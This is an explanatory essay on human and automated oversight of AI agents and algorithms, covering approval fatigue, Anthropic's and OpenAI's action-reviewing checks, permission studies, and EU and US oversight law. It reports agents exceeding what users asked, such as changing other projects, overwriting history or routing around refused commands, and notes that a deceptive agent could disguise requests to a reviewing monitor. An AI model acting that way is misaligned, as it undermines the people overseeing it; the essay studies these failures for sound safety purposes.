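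A refusal can be unclear too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. After one interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. A programmer who won't let an agent delete a database may object to only that command or may want the data left alone, and an ordinary "deny" button doesn't distinguish the two.

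### How people answer

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

Many users set their agents to skip some or all approval prompts. By June, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed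 to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and an uninformative prompt in 31, and some involved both.

People are at least partly aware that they do this. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is known as approval fatigue. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

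Some proposed systems learn from past approvals what a user is willing to allow. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if the user was tired or in a hurry when giving those approvals, such a system will learn a preference the user never had.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

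The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's automatic check, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The check blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
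| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the person or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6 percent), compared with 937 (89.0 percent) for the check alone. The person would have stopped six commands that the check missed, which is complementarity in the strict sense, but by a very small margin.

The testers added little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. If they had caught 13.6 percent of the 116 commands that the check missed, as they did overall, they would have stopped about 16 of them instead of six. If one real prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to answer about a million prompts to stop those six extra commands.

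Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people and don't show how any one person changed as they tired. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to click from the start.

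Anthropic sells the agent and built the check, so it had an interest in the result. The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose company's data is at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment planted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent, and the results don't show how many harmless commands each side would have blocked.

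These doubts don't explain the whole gap. Even if testers had been three times as vigilant on their own projects, they would still have missed more than half of the commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and writer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check let 11 percent through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

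### Real sessions and the new default

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant anything at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check.

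This evidence is closer to real work, but it is a weaker comparison of the two modes. Users chose their own mode, so those in different modes may have given the agent different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even if the modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If monitoring flags 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6 percent for manual and 2.4 percent for automatic.

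On August 14 Anthropic made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The user is now on the loop for most actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

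Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that reviewers caught only 14 percent, because the testers were answering one routine prompt after another, and the experiment didn't measure how well people examine a single important change. In March, Anthropic conceded that for people who review every action carefully, an earlier version of the check was "arguably a regression".

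That version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had consented. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Programmers have an advantage over the check in such cases because they know what they meant.

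OpenAI has a similar check for Codex, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewing agent approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Sessions stopped for approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

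The OpenAI reviewer blocked 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its authority, close to Anthropic's 89 percent, though the cases differed. Trębacz and colleagues didn't test people on the same cases. They warn that the reviewer receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't detect harm done inside it, and that a deceptive agent could make a request look harmless.

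### Are people better at judging plans?

Users treat plans differently from individual commands. They approve almost every command but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, 13 times the rate for individual approval prompts.

Users can review an agent's plan more easily than its individual commands, partly because a plan concerns things they know about. A programmer may have no idea what a command does but know whether a shop should correct last year's refunds as well as future ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and before-and-after views of a file give reviewers the most information, while command prompts, the most common format in practice, give the least, usually a single line of code. Plans also arrive less often than commands, so users are less likely to form a habit of approving them automatically.

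None of this shows that people catch more mistakes in plans. A user may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or want the work done in another order. For a fair comparison, researchers could plant an error in a plan, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many people notice. Most of the developers interviewed about joint planning didn't read plans thoroughly, which is a reason for caution.

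An approved plan doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. But a user might approve a plan to "update the test data" without considering that the agent could delete the test database to do it. Reviewing plans is probably a better use of a person's attention than reviewing commands, but something else then has to check the commands.

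### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

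Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

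The figures fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some beginners may have just left it on. More interruptions could mean that users were watching more closely, or that unsupervised agents go wrong more often. Nobody counted how often users failed to interrupt when they should have, which would show whether this kind of supervision works.

The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so an agent that confidently misreads the tax rules won't ask about them.

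Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, probably because complex tasks have more steps. Salerno and colleagues' respondents, who used agents from several companies, also used a mix of supervision methods. The most common was interrupting or redirecting the agent, at 69 percent. About half checked the result at the end, about half set limits in advance, and 40 percent sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring.

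### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these habits will get worse, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who oversee agents while trying to get their own work done. As agents improve, their users pay less attention and get less practice at judging the work.

Mitchell and colleagues add a potential feedback loop that has no counterpart in Bainbridge's plants. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. Suppose one version of an agent ends its work with a confident summary, and another lists three uncertainties. A tired programmer approves the first more quickly. If the developer counts approvals as success, the next version will produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim, even though no developer intended this, and its users will check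 even less.

The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people stop paying attention, which the tester study and Salerno's survey support well. The second is that people lose the ability to judge the work even when they pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence for this, including reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that evidence is only distantly related to a programmer's skill at spotting a bad database command. The colonoscopy studies didn't point to a large and lasting loss of skill either.

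If people did lose their skills, the harm would be considerable. Anthropic had a model rate users' expertise in their task, then compared sessions of similar kind and value. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without achieving anything 19 percent of the time, and others 5 to 7 percent. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people who learn a job with agents from the beginning, because they may never acquire the expertise.

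Their remedies address both claims:

- **Deliberate friction:** The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important.
- **Fewer, larger decisions:** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together.
- **Rotation and breaks:** People move between tasks, or between working with and without AI, and share long periods of oversight.
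- **Kept skills:** People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Planted errors:** The organisation inserts known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them, and a miss can trigger a break or retraining.
- **Separate roles:** The person who approves the work isn't someone who benefits from its approval.

Friction has the best experimental support of these, but it removed less than half of the harm from wrong advice in Buçinca's experiment on meals. Adding it to every prompt would also be self-defeating, because prompts are what wear people out. Planted errors are promising because they measure attention directly, much as Anthropic's study did, although Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Separating roles is hardest for ordinary users of coding agents, who approve each step because they want the task finished.

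Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The approval figures support their view so far, since the approval rate has risen as users have gained experience.

### Automatic checks inside limits that people set

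The alternative is to stop relying on people to inspect routine steps. People would decide what an agent may access, an automatic check would enforce those limits and judge the doubtful cases, and people would handle the few that remain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but only to supplement human review and only for properties that don't require judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI go further and let a model make most of the judgements.

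People can catch more dangerous commands when they are asked for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. If a session has 100 prompts, each equally likely to be dangerous, a person who catches 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 and 5 percent in the rest will catch 11 percent overall. If a filter shows the person only the 20 riskiest prompts, and these include 80 percent of the dangerous commands, the person will catch 17 percent of those, or 13.6 percent of the total. Both overall rates are low, so it matters whether the filter blocks a risky command or only asks the person about it.

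Whether people will set useful limits is less certain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

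| | Approve every action | Model allows or asks | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide each time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 were ones the person approved when asked. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action and no requested one, but only ten of the 35 people chose it.

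Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The difference between the model's group and the rule-setters was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the model had sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved almost half of them. If it had blocked uncertain actions instead of sending them to the user, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven actions the user wanted.

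A limit protects people only if it determines in advance what the agent can do, and technical limits do this better than a rule to "ask". The programmer can give the agent a copy of the shop's database, so that nothing the programmer approves can damage the real one. Willison favours keeping data and tools that could do harm out of the agent's reach in this way. OpenAI likewise advises companies to adjust the sandbox first if their reviewer gets too many routine requests, instead of training the reviewer to approve them.

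Such limits don't define the task, so somebody still has to compare the result with the request. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed others as well, all within its permissions. It also matters who writes the policy for the automatic check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examines five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. Anthropic and OpenAI now let organisations add their own rules, so an employee's agent may work within limits the employee didn't choose.

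## Oversight required by law

A company that sells a coding agent can decide whether a person approves each step, but a bank that uses a program to refuse loans in the European Union has less choice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without human involvement, and the EU's AI Act will require developers to build riskier AI systems so that people can oversee them. American rules on autonomous weapons require human judgement but don't specify when a person must exercise it.

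### Article 22: no decision by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this right as a prohibition in its SCHUFA judgment, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), so a bank can break the rule even if no applicant complains.

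Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. In each case the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The bank can therefore either put an officer in the loop or rely on an exception and have an officer ready for applicants who object.

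Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems almost any company could easily avoid it by having someone click "confirm". Wilson and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside the article because a person has some part in the decision. Those affected would still have the ordinary right to see their own data, but would lose the right to an explanation of the logic behind the decision.

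Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, so an officer who has to confirm whatever the program decides doesn't count. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) likewise defines automated decisions by their lack of "meaningful human involvement", and connects Article 22 with an 825-million-euro fine on Uber.

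### When a score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

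If SCHUFA was right, nobody was both able and required to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA could explain it but had no duty to, because it hadn't decided anything. The lender might have had that duty, but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court closed this gap by going through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay.
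- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring was automatic, so the score met this condition whatever the lender did with it later.
- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

A score on which the lender "draws strongly" therefore already counts as the decision. An agency that produces such scores must qualify for one of the three exceptions and give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

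The third step depends on how lenders use the scores, which the judges didn't investigate themselves. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that they relied on the German court's description. A lender that could show it uses the scores differently might get a different result.

### A clerk who accepts 98 percent of scores

Suppose a clerk receives an agency's score with every loan application and follows it 98 percent of the time. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff follow the scores for almost all credit decisions, which would include this clerk. But the judgment sets no percentage, and the finding it relied on concerned only what happens after a poor score. Here are two clerks who each handle 1,000 applications, 950 with good scores and 50 with poor ones:

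| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Good scores | Approves all 950 | Approves 930, refuses 20 |
| Poor scores | Refuses 30, approves 20 | Refuses all 50 |
| Scores followed | 98% | 98% |
| Poor scores that end in refusal | 60% | 100% |

For clerk B's applicants, a poor score always means refusal, so the score falls within the court's reasoning. Clerk A approves two in five applicants with poor scores, and refusing the rest can hardly be called "almost all cases". The overall rate of 98 percent doesn't show this difference because most scores are good and nobody disputes them.

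A third clerk is harder to classify. The clerk refuses 49 of the 50 applicants with poor scores, but reads each file closely and would have refused most of them without the score. The refusal rate fits the court's description, but the court also wrote that the score must play "a determining role", and here the score changed few of the decisions.

The bank could find out by hiding the scores on another 50 such files. If the clerk still refuses 45, the scores make little difference, but if the clerk refuses only 15, the scores cause most of the refusals. The judgment doesn't require this experiment, but it would be a better test than the refusal rate because it measures the scores' influence directly. An applicant can't run it, so the bank should have to. The GDPR already requires companies to demonstrate that they comply with its basic principles.

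The judgment is less clear about a bank that writes its own scoring program, as in the delivery van example. The bank then both holds the information and refuses the loan, so the applicant doesn't face the gap that worried the court. But the court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't obviously depend on who owns the program, and under the 2018 guidelines the refusal would in any case count as fully automated if the clerk had no real influence on it.

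The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. An early compromise draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

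### Article 14: able to understand, doubt and stop

The AI Act regulates the system more than the decision. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

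- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each case. A bank could have its program refuse loans automatically while an officer on the loop monitors the refusals and can reverse them. That might satisfy Article 14 but still break Article 22, unless an exception applied. If an officer decides every application personally but doesn't understand the program's scores, the bank may satisfy Article 22 while the program falls short of Article 14.

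Article 14 does require a person in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, border control, migration or asylum, where a false match could lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

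The mention of automation bias is unusual, because legislators seldom write a psychological finding into a statute. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on developers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but the bank gives an officer 500 files a day, which leaves less than a minute for each in an eight-hour shift. The Act requires the bank to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't limit their workload. Awareness of the bias may not be enough either, since wrong advice has misled even doctors with training in AI.

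No bank has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Credit assessment is in the first group, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU postponed the requirement because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

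Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a developer first sells a credit program in November 2027, a bank can buy a copy in 2029 and neither has to meet the new requirements, unless the design has changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### Human judgement over the use of force

The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons, and its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is looser than either EU rule. Under the 2023 version, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. It permits such weapons because a commander can exercise judgment before activating one.

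The directive relies mainly on checks before anyone uses a weapon. It calls for training and realistic testing, and senior officials generally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces receive it. Some weapons don't need this approval, including supervised ones that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for a person to answer. An autonomous weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

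Such checks make more sense than a stop button against attacks that fast. But judgement exercised in advance loses its value as conditions change. A commander who switches on a weapon for ten minutes over open sea can largely foresee what it will encounter. If the same weapon guards a road for a week, the commander can't know who will travel on it. The directive's term "appropriate" could cover both cases, and the rewrite President Trump ordered in June 2026 may change the standard again.

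Governments have made vaguer commitments to each other. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published a written account in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" might describe a soldier who approves each strike, an operator who can call one off, or a general who chose the area a month earlier, and without a written text neither government can hold the other to any of these meanings.

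### Oversight in name only

A rule can put a person beside a machine without giving that person the knowledge, time and power to correct it. Such oversight exists in name only. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that this is the normal result of such rules and that it does harm. Green examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by government. The argument has five steps:

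1. The policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they can't, because they follow bad advice and override good advice.
3. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They still make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because someone appears to be checking.
5. When an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the overseer instead of answering for their own choices.

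Mitchell and colleagues find that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, complains in the IAPP article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

The second step is too strong as a general claim. The testers of a coding agent approved most of the dangerous commands, but the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had evidence and experience of their own, caught many faulty scores. Green's third step therefore holds for rules that let anyone act as the reviewer, whatever they know, but not for every rule.

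The fourth step is harder to establish because it concerns what agencies would have done without such a rule. Wilson and colleagues give the example of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved in theirs. This explains why a company might invent an overseer, but it isn't evidence of how many companies did so.

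Green's objection is also stronger against Article 22 than against Article 14. Under Article 22, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition, so a company gains a great deal by involving someone. Article 14 aims especially at risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, so a developer can't lawfully substitute attentive human oversight for an accurate program. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those other requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

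### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish named this after the crumple zone of a car, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, after which public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their task.

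A fatal accident in March 2018 shows why human oversight is needed and how it can fail. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if needed, but was looking at a phone.

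Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures, supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency.

One way to judge whether the driver was a crumple zone is to consider what an alert, well-trained person could have done in the same seat. Nobody could reliably prevent a mistake by the C-RAM gun in half a second, so blaming its operator would be unfair. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian in time, so the driver was partly at fault. But Uber was also at fault, because it had designed a job in which one person watched a mostly competent machine for hours, and people predictably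 lose attention doing such work. The outcome in court reflected only the driver's fault.

Article 14 could produce similar results. A bank whose program wrongly refuses hundreds of people might reply that its officer had training, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. To avoid making the officer a crumple zone, a court would have to ask how many files the officer handled, what information the files contained, and what happened to officers who often overrode the program.

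### Proof before reliance

Green proposes a two-stage process that a government agency must complete before it uses an algorithm. First, the agency must justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification, and the agency may go ahead only with democratic approval. The Pentagon's senior reviews resemble the first stage more closely than either EU article does, although officials conduct them inside the department.

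Proof that human oversight works would have to include the harm overseers do as well as the errors they catch. Suppose a welfare office tests a program that decides claims, with caseworkers checking its decisions. If the caseworkers correct 15 mistakes but overturn 19 correct decisions, a report of only the corrections would make the oversight look successful.

One difficulty with Green's proposal is that the office would carry on as before until it had such evidence, usually with caseworkers deciding alone. They may be less accurate than the program, even if nobody has compared them. The demand for proof is therefore fairest where the office also tests its existing decisions. In some settings, such as bail, the correct answers are partly unknowable, so a strict standard of proof might rule out every arrangement.

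Others defend oversight rules for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as accountability. A named official who signs a refusal can face questions about it in court and can decline to sign. This argument is good when the official has real power over the result, but otherwise the signature only identifies who will take the blame.

The right to be heard is a better defence, because being heard can matter to someone who loses a benefit even if the decision stands. An appeal also gives the reviewer a different task from the one Green criticises. The reviewer sees fewer cases, each with an objection attached, and often learns information the program lacked. The applicant with the van could explain that the missed payment was the bank's own error.

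But appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If ten of those 100 appeal and the reviewer corrects eight of the refusals, 92 mistakes remain. The people affected may never suspect a mistake, so the bank will have to look for them itself by checking a sample of uncontested refusals.
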